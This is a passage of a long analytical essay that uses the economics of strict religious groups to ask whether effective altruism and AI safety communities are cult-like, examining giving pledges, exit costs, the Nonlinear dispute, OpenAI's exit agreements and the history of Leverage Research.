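Suppose four committed members give 10 hours a week each and six casual members give 2. The average is (4 × 10 + 6 × 2) / 10 = 5.2. If membership is worth that average to everyone and life outside is worth 3, all ten stay. The group then bans alcohol, which lowers the value of membership by 3 for the committed members and by 6 for the casual members, because they have more of a social life elsewhere.

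| Situation | Average hours | Each committed member nets | Each casual member nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Rule in force, nobody has left yet | 5.2 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| Casual members have left | 10 | 7 | 3, outside the group |

The committed members net 7, more than they had when the group asked nothing of them. A casual member who came back alone would lower the average to 8.4 and net only 2.4, so no casual member has a reason to return.

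The arrangement is fragile, though. On the day the ban begins, the committed members net 2.2, less than they would get by leaving, so they have to trust that the others will leave. If the ban lowered everyone's benefit by 3, all ten would have the same reason to quit, and the group would dissolve. The ban also reduces the ten people's total benefit from 52 to 46, because the six who left lost more than the four who stayed gained.

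Screening out casual members gets harder as a group grows. With 400 committed members instead of four, one more casual member barely changes the average, and 57 could join before the next would be better off staying out. A large strict group is therefore likely to have some free riders.

### Evidence from a laboratory, churches and communes

*Cooperation through unproductive costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested the theory without any doctrine or leader. Participants divided money between a private account and a group pot, which the experimenters multiplied for everyone's benefit. Participants could also choose their group, and in the costliest groups each dollar they kept paid out only 55 cents, while the other 45 cents went to no one. More than half of the people the researchers classed as cooperators chose to lose money this way, while non-cooperators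 overwhelmingly refused. Members of the costliest groups gave about 85 per cent of their money to the pot, against 35 per cent in the mid-cost groups and 15 per cent in the cheapest.

This is good evidence that people will choose a pointless cost to get better company. Some of the difference must come from substitution, since keeping a dollar is less tempting when it pays only 55 cents. Unlike a real high-demand group, the experiment also left participants' friends, jobs and homes untouched.

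The evidence from churches supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. *Why Churches Need Free-riders* (McBride 2014) uses American survey data from 1987 to 1989, in which members of strict denominations gave an average of 3.4 per cent of their income and members of other denominations gave 2.2 per cent. Mormons gave 6.2 per cent and Unitarian Universalists 0.8 per cent. But Jehovah's Witnesses, who are strict by most standards, gave 2 per cent, less than the Presbyterians. Witnesses spend a lot of time preaching door to door, so money is a poor measure of what their church asks of them. Some samples are also tiny, with only 29 Witnesses and 11 Unitarians.

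Members of strict churches were also a little happier with their churches. They gave them an average grade of 3.19 for meeting their spiritual needs, where an A counts as 4, compared with 2.82 in the less strict churches. People who found the rules unbearable had presumably already left, so the average for strict churches doesn't include them.

Communes are a harder test because members who shirk can ruin them. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected the rules and rituals of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but secular communes that demanded more did not. Sosis and Bressler concluded that the theory was partly right but needed to take more account of ritual and religious belief.

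The secular result makes it harder to use Iannaccone to defend effective altruists, most of whom are not united by faith in God. It suggests that people put up with sacrifices for longer when they think the sacrifices are sacred. But religion may matter less today. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2019), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they controlled for other factors. The number of residents, the commune's age and whether it owned its land all mattered. Bader and colleagues tested religion, not strictness, so their finding doesn't contradict the idea that demands help religious communes.

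A more basic problem with using survival as the measure is that a commune can last because its members love it or because they have nowhere else to go. Strict rules could produce either outcome, and we can't tell which happened from how long the commune lasted.

In *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice*, Berman (2000) studied a case where a group's demands may show both control and commitment. Ultra-Orthodox men in Israel studied full-time in a yeshiva (religious academy) until age 40 on average, even when their families were poor. Students could defer military service, but most went on studying long after they were exempt from it. Berman argues that study signals commitment to a community whose members insure one another against hardship. A man who planned to leave for a better job would be unlikely to spend twenty years earning almost nothing, so neighbours can safely help a man who does.

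State subsidies for the students made the problem worse. In the working-paper version, Berman argues that when a government subsidises membership of a group that demands sacrifice, the group demands more sacrifice until it offsets the subsidy. About 60 per cent of the community's men of prime working age were in yeshiva, and the community was fast outgrowing its resources. Each father may have been choosing sensibly given what the others were doing, even though the community as a whole got poorer.

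### When a willing member gets stuck

Iannaccone thinks the question of control is settled. *The Market for Martyrs* (Iannaccone 2006) reviews research on the new religions of the 1960s to 1980s and calls membership "costly—but not crazy". He attributes joining and staying to rational choice and friendship. His best example is a study of the Unification Church in the mid-1960s, when its American branch had about a dozen members. The sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark found that the members had been friends before they met the church's missionary. Lectures, press releases and radio spots had won no converts. Later recruits were friends or relatives of members, or had become close to one, and many had just moved to San Francisco. People with strong ties to disapproving outsiders almost never joined.

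This is persuasive about how people join. But Iannaccone goes too far when he adds that nearly all the claims of the anti-cult movement were overblown, mistaken or outright lies. Hassan says his recruiters hid their church from him, and Barker, whose figures Iannaccone relies on, found members who were afraid to discuss their doubts. People who join because their friends are inside may also stay for that reason after they have stopped believing. Iannaccone himself found that great sacrifice can coexist with doubt and a high chance of leaving.

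In the worked example, rules that screened out casual members can later trap the committed ones. After the casual members leave, the committed net 7 and could get 3 outside. Suppose that ten years later they have lost touch with old friends and let their qualifications lapse, so life outside is worth only 1 to them. The group could then raise the burden of its rules from 3 to 9, and they would still have no reason to leave, since 10 − 9 = 1. They would be far worse off than the 5.2 they had at the beginning, so a group can exploit its members even when staying is a rational choice in the economist's sense.

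Three things help to distinguish demands that screen for commitment from demands that trap members: whether people knew about the demands before they accepted them, whether the demands grew once members had fewer alternatives, and whether the leaders meet them too. Exempting a leader doesn't help to screen members. If anything, a leader's sacrifice should reassure members more than anyone else's. Iannaccone concedes in a footnote that cult leaders often enjoyed worldly luxuries while they preached self-denial to everyone else, which damages his case more than he allows.

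### What effective altruists give up

Effective altruists make sacrifices that look much like those of a strict church. The theory of strict churches explains these sacrifices only if they are a condition of belonging, or at least set people apart, and if the group produces something its members share.

| Sacrifice | Does anyone require it? | Does it set people apart? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
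| Giving 10 per cent | Only for a place on the list of pledgers | Slightly. Some pledgers display a small orange diamond on social media | Mostly the people whom the charities help |
| Avoiding meat | No, though some shared meals are vegetarian by default | More at a family dinner than among young people in a big city | Mostly animals |
| Changing career | No, but it opens up jobs and grants within the movement | Yes, if the experience counts for little elsewhere | Outsiders, if the work succeeds, and colleagues who share knowledge and contacts |
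| Moving to a centre such as Berkeley | Some employers and training programmes do | Yes, since it takes people away from family and old friends | Largely the members, who gain friends, housemates and job leads |

The pledge is the most visible of these demands and fits the theory worst. Giving What We Can, an EA organisation, started it in 2009. By August 2026, according to the organisation's *The 🔸10% Pledge*, 11,153 people in 118 countries had promised to give at least a tenth of their income until they retire. Another 1,603 had made a trial pledge, choosing their own percentage and a period of six months to five years. Only 22 had promised to give away everything above an allowance they set themselves. If the movement rewarded people for ever larger sacrifices, more of them would probably have made this last promise.

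Officially, breaking the giving pledge has few consequences. EA Funds' *Pledge Information* describes it as a voluntary commitment with no legal force, enforced only by the pledger's conscience. Giving What We Can removes pledgers from its list if they fill in a resignation form, according to its page *How can I resign or unpledge for my pledge?* But the organisation does want people to feel bound. Its page *How permanent is a giving pledge?* compares the pledge to marriage, in which couples arrange their lives so that it is hard to back out.

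Giving What We Can admits in *Our Mistakes* that some of its past publicity presented the pledge as something to take quickly, and that readers could not always tell whether they were allowed to end it. It added an explanation in 2017 and now recommends a temporary pledge to people who are unsure of their future finances. By Margaret Singer's standard, which depends on what people know when they agree, the unclear publicity was a real fault, but a fairly small one because people could easily stop donating.

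Many people who take the Giving What We Can pledge to donate 10 per cent of their income apparently stop keeping it. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield 2025) reports that only about 30 per cent of pledgers are recording donations with the organisation five years after they start. Recording is optional, so some of the others may still be giving, but surveys of people who weren't recording found no meaningful sign that most of them were. A recorded donation also doesn't prove that someone gave the full 10 per cent. The exact share who keep the pledge is unknown, but it is probably well under half after five years.

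Giving What We Can's newer *2025 Impact evaluation* found that pledgers drop out faster than the organisation had previously estimated, although those who stay give more over time. People who make a trial pledge before committing to 10 per cent are much more likely to stay than the average pledger. Screening would produce this pattern, because people who have already lived on less for a year know what the pledge costs, and those who disliked it have left. An outside analysis, *GWWC's giving multiplier*, found that earlier pledgers give more than later ones, and attributed this to the most zealous people having joined first.

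Taking the pledge is a weak signal of commitment, particularly for a student who promises a tenth of an income they don't yet have, while keeping it for ten years is a strong one. The pledge is also poor evidence of control, because most people seem to abandon this lifelong promise without punishment.

Most of the benefit also goes to people outside the group. Pledgers gave more than $50 million in 2024, according to Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025), and a malaria net protects a child whether or not the donor's friends are free riders. A pledger therefore has little selfish reason to want half-hearted donors out. Whitfield says the organisation's long-term goal is a million pledgers, and its *Announcing our 2026 strategy* set a target of about 1,500 new pledgers for 2026, up from about 1,100 in 2025.

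Strict churches also want to grow, and they welcome more casual participants than Iannaccone's original theory would suggest. McBride points out that nearly 8 million Jehovah's Witnesses preach each month, while a similar number of people come to meetings without actively contributing. Mormon congregations even send visitors to the homes of members who they know give little. McBride argues that people learn to value a religion by taking part in it, so a church takes the risk of letting newcomers benefit without contributing in the hope that they will contribute later. Free books and trial pledges could work the same way for effective altruism, so an easy welcome for newcomers doesn't prove that the movement demands little of its core members.

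The investment can go wrong, as it did with the free riders in Haight-Ashbury. If Leaf attracted careerists, as the Cherwell writer feared, they were similar free riders.

The theory also explains why the movement doesn't require members to wear a uniform. Carvalho describes a model in which groups with low-paid members use stigmatising rules to get more of their time, while groups with well-paid members relax the rules and take their money. Early effective altruism fits the well-paid case because its members included software engineers and traders who earned money in order to give it away.

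Carvalho also suggests that odd beliefs can sort people. Someone may join a group because they find its ideas easy to entertain and know they will get along with others who do too. That sounds like many rationalists, who enjoy arguments that would bore or annoy many other people. It doesn't follow that they believe in the danger of AI because they want the company, and Carvalho's model has nothing to do with whether a belief is true.

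Iannaccone's theory fits effective altruists and AI safety researchers best on careers and relocation. A Berkeley house full of people who work on the same problem is better when everyone in it is serious, and a researcher who has crossed an ocean to live there probably is. But nobody announces these sacrifices as requirements, the way a church announces its ban on alcohol. People make them gradually, by taking one job and then another, by moving, and by seeing less of their old friends. New arrivals in a strange city are also the people Lofland and Stark found most likely to join the Unification Church, because they had few ties to anyone else.

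How much the move narrows their choices depends on the work they do there. A machine-learning researcher can often earn more at an ordinary technology company, and so still has good options outside the movement. Someone who has spent the same eight years organising the movement's events may find that only the movement values that experience. The yeshiva student of 40, who also chose his path voluntarily, has the same problem much more severely.

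## How hard it is to leave

Members of these communities are free to leave, though people who are free to leave a group can still lose a lot by doing so. Members swear no oath, and a tired effective altruist can stop turning up. Defenders of the communities rely on this freedom more than on any other point.

### Costs on purpose and costs by accident

A commenter on the EA Forum argued that if leaving a group would hurt you badly, the group can press you to conform, work harder and put up with strange hierarchies. Plenty of ordinary groups are hard to leave, but in this account a cult differs in that it deliberately makes leaving harder, by moving people away or making them cut off other relationships, so that it can ask more of them.

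The commenter, an effective altruist, had not seen the movement do that. It tolerated critics and outside commitments better than most groups the commenter had joined. Leaving was still hard, because effective altruists choose to live together, date one another and work for the same organisations, often because they feel most at ease among people who are odd in the same way. The commenter worried that this made it easier for the movement to become cultish later.

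Shunning, threats and debts to the group are obstacles to leaving that somebody imposes. Other obstacles, such as losing a home or having a CV that only like-minded employers value, usually arise because members' work, housing and friendships overlap. The distinction helps in assigning blame and in predicting what might happen, since whoever imposed an obstacle can make it worse. It matters much less to the person leaving. People can also exploit obstacles that nobody planned. For example, a manager who is also an employee's landlord can put pressure on them just by mentioning the lease.

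Fear is hard to place on either side. Hassan's fellow members learned to expect disaster if they left. A researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone, and that few people are trying to prevent it, can feel that quitting makes the catastrophe slightly more likely. This fear follows from her beliefs, so nobody has to teach it to her, but a colleague can still exploit it.

### How many people leave

*More empirical data on value drift* (Todd 2020) collects estimates of how many effective altruists drop out, meaning they both leave the community and stop doing work it considers high-impact. Wildeford's *EA Survey 2018* examines the same question using the movement's own regular survey.

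| Group | Period | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 people whom one effective altruist knew | 5 years | 7 of the 16 who gave half their income (or did something equivalent) no longer did so, nor did 14 of the 22 who gave a tenth | Measures reduced commitment. Most of the seven still gave about a tenth |
| The Centre for Effective Altruism's team in 2011 | 9 years | 3 of 17 dropped out | Very few people, from the movement's earliest days |
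| Guests at a weekend retreat in 2014 | 6 years | 10 of 69 dropped out, but only 1 of the 24 speakers | Todd and colleagues judged who was still involved |
| EA Survey respondents | 2014 to 2018 | About 40% disappeared | Anyone who stopped answering surveys looks like a dropout |
| Giving What We Can pledgers | 5 years | About 26% stopped or went silent | Stretches one year's figures over five |
| People who made major career changes that 80,000 Hours tracked | About 2 years | None of about 27 dropped out | Few people leave so soon after changing jobs |

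The survey estimate compares the roughly 1,500 people who took the survey in 2014 with the 885 people who took it in 2018 and had joined by 2014. Wildeford also matched email addresses and found that only 15 per cent of the people who gave one in 2015 gave it again in 2018. But only 27 per cent of those who gave one in 2017 gave it again a year later, so this method mostly measures who retakes the survey.

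Todd guessed that about 10 per cent of the most committed and socially integrated members would drop out or become less involved over five years, compared with 40 per cent of pledgers with little other involvement. The 40 per cent figure now looks too low, given how few pledgers still record their donations after five years. Todd was writing before the collapse of FTX, and warned that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal.

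As with long-lived communes, low dropout among the best-connected members could mean that they are happy or that they would lose the most by leaving. *Retention in EA*, which draws on conversations with about 20 people, mostly organisers of local groups, shows how hard it is to separate the two. The main reasons it gives for staying include friends and career benefits, which are also much of what people give up by leaving. The reasons it gives for leaving are ordinary: people couldn't find a way to contribute, didn't fit in, fell out with someone, moved house, had a child or burned out.

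*Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports a survey of 398 people about a year after FTX collapsed. Compared with a year earlier, 39 per cent were less engaged and 29 per cent were more engaged. About 6 per cent had stopped attending the movement's events, and 3 per cent had stopped donating to its projects. Most of these changes were common only among people whose satisfaction was below the midpoint of the scale. This suggests that dissatisfied members can pull back when they want to, although people who had left completely were unlikely to answer the survey.

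The evidence on long-standing members is less comforting. In the 2024 survey, people who had joined before 2010 rated their satisfaction with the community at 6.25 out of 10, while those who joined in 2024 rated it at 7.55. Moss and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in earlier surveys and pointed out that if unhappy members were leaving, the longest-standing members should be more satisfied than newcomers. They also acknowledged that the early joiners might always have been harder to please. Long-standing members may also care more about the cause than about the other people in the community. The gap is still the best statistical hint that some people stay in a community they no longer much like.

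Bad treatment drives some people out. In 2019 the survey asked respondents why former members who had seemed to them a good fit had left. The most common explanation was lack of interest in the ideas, at 31 per cent, followed by bad experiences with other effective altruists, at 30 per cent. Respondents cited bad experiences more often for people who had been highly engaged. These explanations are guesses by acquaintances, and the survey didn't establish what the bad experiences were.

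### Going quietly

Most departures leave no public trace. In *Why I'm leaving*, MRo (2024), an effective altruist, describes leaving as "a story of growing apart". MRo had been excited to find a community that combined a wish to help with reason and science. Years later the excitement had faded, the community had changed, and the dedicated people with great projects had become harder to see within it. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a resignation letter in which he talked about taking a degree in poetry.

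Leaving can also be partial. In the survey after FTX, 31 per cent of respondents had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. The movement has no membership roll to resign from, so someone can drift for years without deciding whether they have left.

For *Becoming an Ex* (1988), the sociologist Helen Rose Ebaugh, a former nun, interviewed 185 people who had left much more clearly defined roles, such as nun, doctor, police officer or spouse. They tended to begin with doubts, look for alternatives, reach a turning point, and then build a new identity that still had to accommodate the old one. One former rationalist described something close to this turning point, having excused one small thing after another until a rapid series of shocks changed how they saw the whole community.

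Ebaugh found that grief, confusion and a lost sense of purpose are common after leaving any role that has absorbed a person's life, so former members' accounts of these feelings aren't enough by themselves to show that a group was a cult.

### Jessica Taylor's breakdown

In 2015 Jessica Taylor turned down a job at Google to work for less money at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's research nonprofit. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she writes that the work was fun at first and that she made many lasting friends. Around 2017 the institute's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, and much of the research became secret. She recalls being told not to ask colleagues what they were working on. When she doubted the new timeline, people told her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI.

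She and others grew distant from old friends and family, who didn't understand why the work mattered so much. In October 2017, after losing sleep and taking psychedelics to try to fix several mental problems at once, she had a psychotic break. She believed she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and was severely depressed for months. By her count, at least three other people in the immediate circle of MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality also spent time in psychiatric institutions.

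Taylor kept mostly silent for four years, largely out of fear, until a former employee of Leverage Research published an account of that organisation. She objects to making "cult" the main charge, because she thinks normal companies also cause their employees a lot of psychological harm. She doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google.

In a comment on Taylor's post, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind Slate Star Codex, instead blamed a circle around Michael Vassar, who had once run MIRI. Alexander alleged that the circle made people paranoid about MIRI, encouraged them to take psychedelics, and discouraged them from seeking treatment for psychosis. He admitted he lacked hard evidence for all of this. After speaking to Vassar, who disagreed, he updated the comment. They agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses in one part of the rationalist network around 2017, but Vassar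 may not have been a central member of it. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly started some of the ideas involved, which Vassar still denied.

Taylor answered two months later in *Occupational Infohazards*. She wrote that she had taken psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, and that friends who were in touch with him had decided to send her to hospital. She added that at least two other former MIRI employees had become psychotic without significant contact with him. She gave him a small share of the responsibility and gave more to MIRI's secrecy and the work itself, which included thinking seriously about future AI that might torture vast numbers of people. She saw her delusion that she was creating hell as a natural extension of that work.

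Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, wrote that Taylor was "truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalls them" but had misunderstood some conversations. For example, when he said "we" needed a plan to protect the world from AI, he meant humanity, not MIRI. He also said he was sad about her bad experience and worried that a reply from a former employer might discourage others from speaking. Taylor thanked him and linked to his comment from her post.

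Nobody can work out from these recollections how much her job, her friends, the drugs and the lack of sleep each contributed. If Alexander was right, his explanation shifts blame away from MIRI, but it doesn't clear the rationalist community, because the harm came from a circle that recruited within it.

Taylor's case is mixed evidence about how hard it is to leave. MIRI did not hold her to a contract of silence, and its director wished her well. But she had come to worry that even criticising the institute might do enormous damage, and that kind of fear can keep people quiet after they leave. Readers' votes may not have encouraged others to speak up. Taylor reports that her post had more than 200 points before Alexander commented, but later had 61, while his comment had 382.

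### The dispute over Nonlinear

Nonlinear, a small organisation founded in 2021, ran prizes, a podcast and an incubator for effective altruists and AI safety projects. Its founders travelled from country to country, and two employees lived with them. *Sharing information about Nonlinear* (Pace, 2023) reports that both employees, whom it calls Alice and Chloe, had terrible experiences and were afraid to talk about them. Nonlinear published a long reply in December 2023, calling the claims false, misleading or exaggerated descriptions of normal things.

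| Subject | The former employees' claims, as Pace reports them | Nonlinear's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | About $1,000 a month in cash, with unclear rules about which other costs Nonlinear would cover | The cash came on top of travel and living expenses, in a package worth about $70,000 a year that Chloe had accepted |
| Money to leave with | Alice had €700 in her account when she quit, and was scared | Alice had said that she owned a business that brought in about $3,000 a month |
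| Isolation | The founders advised them against spending time with "low value people", including family and partners, and refused requests for separate housing | Chloe's boyfriend lived with the group for two of her five months. Alice spent one of her four months with her family and lived apart from the founders for two |
| Speaking afterwards | They feared retaliation, and Alice had received messages from the co-founder Kat Woods that seemed to threaten her career | Alice was spreading damaging falsehoods. Woods warned that if she didn't stop, Woods would tell her own side, which would end Alice's career |

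Pace spent between 100 and 200 hours on the investigation and talked to the founders for about three hours. He disclosed that he had searched for negative information rather than a balanced picture, and that he would pay each of the two women $5,000 after publication. Nonlinear says he refused to look at evidence it had offered before he published. This complaint is serious because some of the facts, such as how long Chloe's boyfriend stayed, were easy to check.

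Both sides nonetheless agree that the employees received most of their pay as food, travel and a bed in their employers' house. Anyone who quit would therefore lose a job and a home at once. Leaving such a household would be hard even with kind employers who threatened nobody. Chloe booked her flight out only after a friend urged her to leave and offered to pay the fare.

The career warning, as Nonlinear itself summarised it, is the closest thing in these cases to a harm imposed on purpose. Whether it was retaliation or self-defence depends on whether Alice was lying, which the two sides still dispute. But such a warning would frighten an honest former employee as much as a dishonest one. Anyone considering a similar complaint would also have noticed that the reply discussed Alice's private life at length, which Nonlinear said it had to do to explain her accusations.

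People in the movement could complain to the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, which had heard many of the concerns about Nonlinear since mid-2022. But the former staff were afraid of Nonlinear finding out that they had raised them, so the team could not properly hear Nonlinear's side and was much less able to help.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest deliberate exit cost in the AI safety world came from a company, OpenAI. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that it asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and barred them from revealing that the promise existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a share in the company that they had already earned.

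Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had left that April without signing. He believed he was giving up equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and The New York Times later valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back, some with Altman's signature. She also reported that some departing employees had only seven days to sign.

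Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the promise not to disparage the company unless it bound both sides. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff criticise them over risks. Eight months before the Vox report, a footnote in Pace's post had mentioned non-disparagement clauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the company had used such terms in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. A California law signed in September 2025 protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

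These terms would score badly on Hassan's checklist, but they are poor evidence that AI safety is a cult. Many companies pay departing staff for their silence, although threatening equity that people have already earned is unusual. The terms silenced safety researchers, and the wider community probably made leaving easier for them, since it gave them an audience and other places to work. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Like many people who publicly resign from jobs in the field, he left his employer but stayed in the AI safety community.

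### The people who don't write

Former members' published accounts come mostly from people with a serious grievance and enough standing to find readers. For *Leaving Cults* (1987), the sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left three controversial religious movements. Of these, 67 per cent said they felt wiser for the experience, and only 9 per cent felt the group had duped or brainwashed them. Memoirs alone would suggest a much worse experience.

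A few dramatic cases are also retold for years. Weiss-Blatt's critical essay *The Rationality Trap*, from September 2025, opens with Taylor's breakdown, which happened almost eight years earlier. Retelling it draws attention to a real harm but adds no new case.

People who leave and say nothing publicly may have had good or bad experiences. Before 2024, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the company's non-disparagement agreement could not even explain why they weren't talking. A commenter on Taylor's post, who described similar experiences, thought that people who take extinction seriously may feel they have to accept the official story, because a few closely connected institutions control nearly all the funding for less conventional work on preventing it.

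The best way to find out how hard it is to leave would be to take a complete list of members and interview everyone who left, whether or not they had a complaint. Todd had such a list for the 2014 retreat. He and his colleagues used their own knowledge and records to count about ten dropouts among the 69 people on it, but he doesn't report asking any of the dropouts what they had lost by leaving.

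## Leverage Research, scored against the criteria

On 30 June 2019 the founder of Leverage Research, the philosopher Geoff Anders, told the staff that their network of projects was no longer serving its purpose, and most of them left. Some former members call Leverage a worthwhile experiment, while others say they still haven't recovered from it. Their accounts are detailed enough to assess Leverage against each item on the checklists, which is hard to do fairly with a whole movement.

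### A theory of the mind

As a teenager, Anders planned to spend his life working out philosophy, then psychology, then society, and then improving the world. He later made a diagram of the plan, and its first box contains the words "Answer all philosophical questions" (Laurenson, *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, 2026).

Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011 on the theory that the main obstacle to solving the world's worst problems is a poor understanding of human behaviour, rather than a lack of money or technology. Jaan Tallinn gave him an initial $100,000, and Peter Thiel followed with hundreds of thousands more. Staff could study almost anything that might improve the world, but most ruled out AI early on because they thought nobody could work on it safely.

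Leverage helped build effective altruism. Its staff held an early conference for the movement in their house in Oakland in 2013, ran another in 2014, and then handed the event to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Tyler Alterman moved into Leverage's building while working for the Centre, and later joined Leverage's staff. Relations soured as the two sides disagreed over how fast the movement should grow. Hesketh-Rowe, who ran the Centre in 2018 and joined Leverage the next year, apologised on Leverage's behalf for having been too adversarial.

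Anders's psychological theory, Connection Theory, holds that people have basic goals, act to achieve them, and adjust their beliefs so that the goals seem achievable. Under the theory, a bad habit rests on some belief, and a person who finds and changes that belief should lose the habit. To find it, people used "charting", which meant drawing boxes and arrows to connect someone's actions with their beliefs. Nevin Freeman, an early employee, tried charting because he felt uneasy walking past strangers. He and a colleague traced the unease to his ideas about how society labels some people creepy, and discussed those ideas until he felt a wave of relaxation. He was noticeably less anxious in public afterwards.

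The staff combined charting with "belief reporting", in which a person firmly intends to tell the truth and then states what they "really" believe. Brennan points out that this can lead people to mistake a passing mood for a discovery about themselves. Someone who is briefly irritated may report that they don't love their partner and then break up with them.

Rationalists argued against Connection Theory from the start. *A Critique of Leverage Research's Connection Theory* (2012) includes Yudkowsky's account of asking Anders what the theory predicted that ordinary cognitive science did not. Anders replied that it predicted people would come to believe their desires would be fulfilled. Yudkowsky thought this sounded much like cognitive dissonance, which psychologists had already studied and revised.

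Leverage eventually took its material on the theory offline, along with a long-term plan and a version of its website about "world-saving". Hesketh-Rowe says it did so because staff found public criticism stressful and time-consuming to answer, and because readers had mistaken a research programme for a finished theory. She thinks removing everything was a mistake.

Anders had an argument for doing without the usual scientific checks. On a walk, he asked Alterman to imagine taking a pill and floating off the ground for five minutes, then floating again after a second pill. Alterman would hardly need a controlled trial to believe in the pills. He and others concluded that they should look for effects too large to need a trial. This reasoning works for levitation, which anybody can see, but works badly for anxiety, headaches and flashes of insight, because they come and go by themselves and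 depend heavily on what people expect.

### Bodywork and demons

In 2015 a funder introduced the staff to an energy healer. Alterman expected nonsense, but by the next day he was twitching on the floor, and colleagues he had thought emotionless were weeping around him. In 2017 the same funder sent a man who taught "bodywork", which at Leverage meant light touch intended to change a person's mental state. The man spoke only in riddles to Alterman, his supposed apprentice.

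That year Anders had also promised Thiel that within three years he would find or create ten "masters", people who excelled at a discipline. He made the promise to raise money for Paradigm Academy, a for-profit sister company that trained people. Bodywork impressed funders quickly, so he had a financial reason not to slow it down.

Emily Crotteau, who had become one of the main practitioners of bodywork, called a meeting about its safety on 4 July 2018. She had listed headaches, fever, nausea and fear among the after-effects. Her colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis and rashes. She recommended slowing the research. Crotteau recalls that Anders then rebuked her for making others less willing to experiment. Anders recalls thinking that Crotteau and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork.

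Brennan's interviewees traced the talk of demons to a fairly ordinary idea, that one person's state of mind can affect another's through facial expressions and other subtle cues. Researchers used "demon" as a metaphor for a mental process that spread this way. Over time, many of them came to believe that the occult was a real and powerful way to manipulate the subconscious. People had to work around someone's beliefs about demons and magic even when deciding whose turn it was to pick up the groceries.

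When colleagues said they could read information from a person several feet away, Freeman suggested a simple test, which was to put the person behind a wall and ask the colleague whether anyone was there. They brought him examples instead, and he could always think of an ordinary explanation.

The fear became acute in late 2018, during a few months that former members call the "Intention War". Some researchers thought that "intention objects", which they sensed in the mind's eye and which seemed to have a will of their own, could spread from person to person. Tee Barnett's colleagues told him he was unknowingly infecting them and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left the subgroup. He had found its cleansing meditations helpful, but he would not let anyone control him on that basis.

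The fear also reached people who had never worked in the psychology groups. *Threads Roundup*, a LessWrong post, describes its writer's housemate, who was dating a former member. The housemate swore the writer to secrecy and said the writer "contained an object". The two ended up with rules against talking or being in the same room, and both moved out a month later.

### Why it broke up

When Hesketh-Rowe explained the break-up in 2019, she described a management problem. She said Leverage had grown into separate teams with their own cultures and needed more central direction, but many staff had joined because there was so little. She did not mention demons or injuries. In its April 2022 paper on "intention research", Leverage acknowledged that the work harmed some people psychologically and physically and greatly increased tension before the break-up. *Threads Roundup* summarises the paper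 as saying that relations had become so bad that Leverage dissolved partly to ease the tension.

The two explanations are compatible, since teams that think they are infecting one another are also hard to manage. But the 2019 account left out the more important one.

Anders still runs an organisation called Leverage Research, which says its mission is to study and support responsible scientific advance. It is much smaller than it was, and its employees don't live together. It had received $80,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to the EA Forum. Leverage offered to reimburse former staff for therapy.

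### Where the accounts conflict

*Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous post from September 2021, started the public argument. ("Leverage 1.0" means the organisation that ended in 2019.) Its author had friends there between 2016 and 2018, had not been harmed, and wrote the post because Anders was raising money again. It is mainly a list of facts about how Leverage worked, for readers to compare with a checklist for high-demand groups.

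Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, followed on 13 October with an essay of more than 8,000 words. Laurenson quotes her as recalling "many months of near constant terror at being mentally invaded". Curzi wrote that she had prayed for hours on most nights to get rid of demons she thought she had caught from colleagues, and that she recognised many of her symptoms on a list of after-effects of cults. Former colleagues told Laurenson that they supported her, and some were grateful that she had spoken out, but many thought she had described other people inaccurately. Some agreed, for example, that they had used the word "séance", but said she had misrepresented what they did.

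The most serious factual dispute concerns Curzi's belief that at least one person had a "psychic break". Laurenson found the person Curzi most likely meant, who denies it, and a manager who says the person worked normally throughout. No professional seems to have diagnosed psychosis in any member. This is some evidence against a breakdown, but weaker than it would be elsewhere, because colleagues at Leverage could easily have missed one. James Dama, a chemical physicist who moved into the building in 2017, heard screaming through the walls, and people assured him that this was a standard result of the psychology programme.

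Alterman and Olli Payne give milder accounts. Alterman thought "high-demand" an odd description of a place where people complained of too much freedom and staff often missed the few compulsory meetings. He says Leverage harmed him in some ways but was good for him on balance. He is a friend of Anders, however, and he later conceded that he was a poor witness for the years after about 2017, when he was working on a cryptocurrency venture. Payne remembers bouldering, baking and a varied group of people who used "world-saving" as a deliberately campy name for improving the world. But before the break-up, Payne had only visited and made friends. Payne started work at Paradigm in August 2019 and later got clients and contacts through Leverage.

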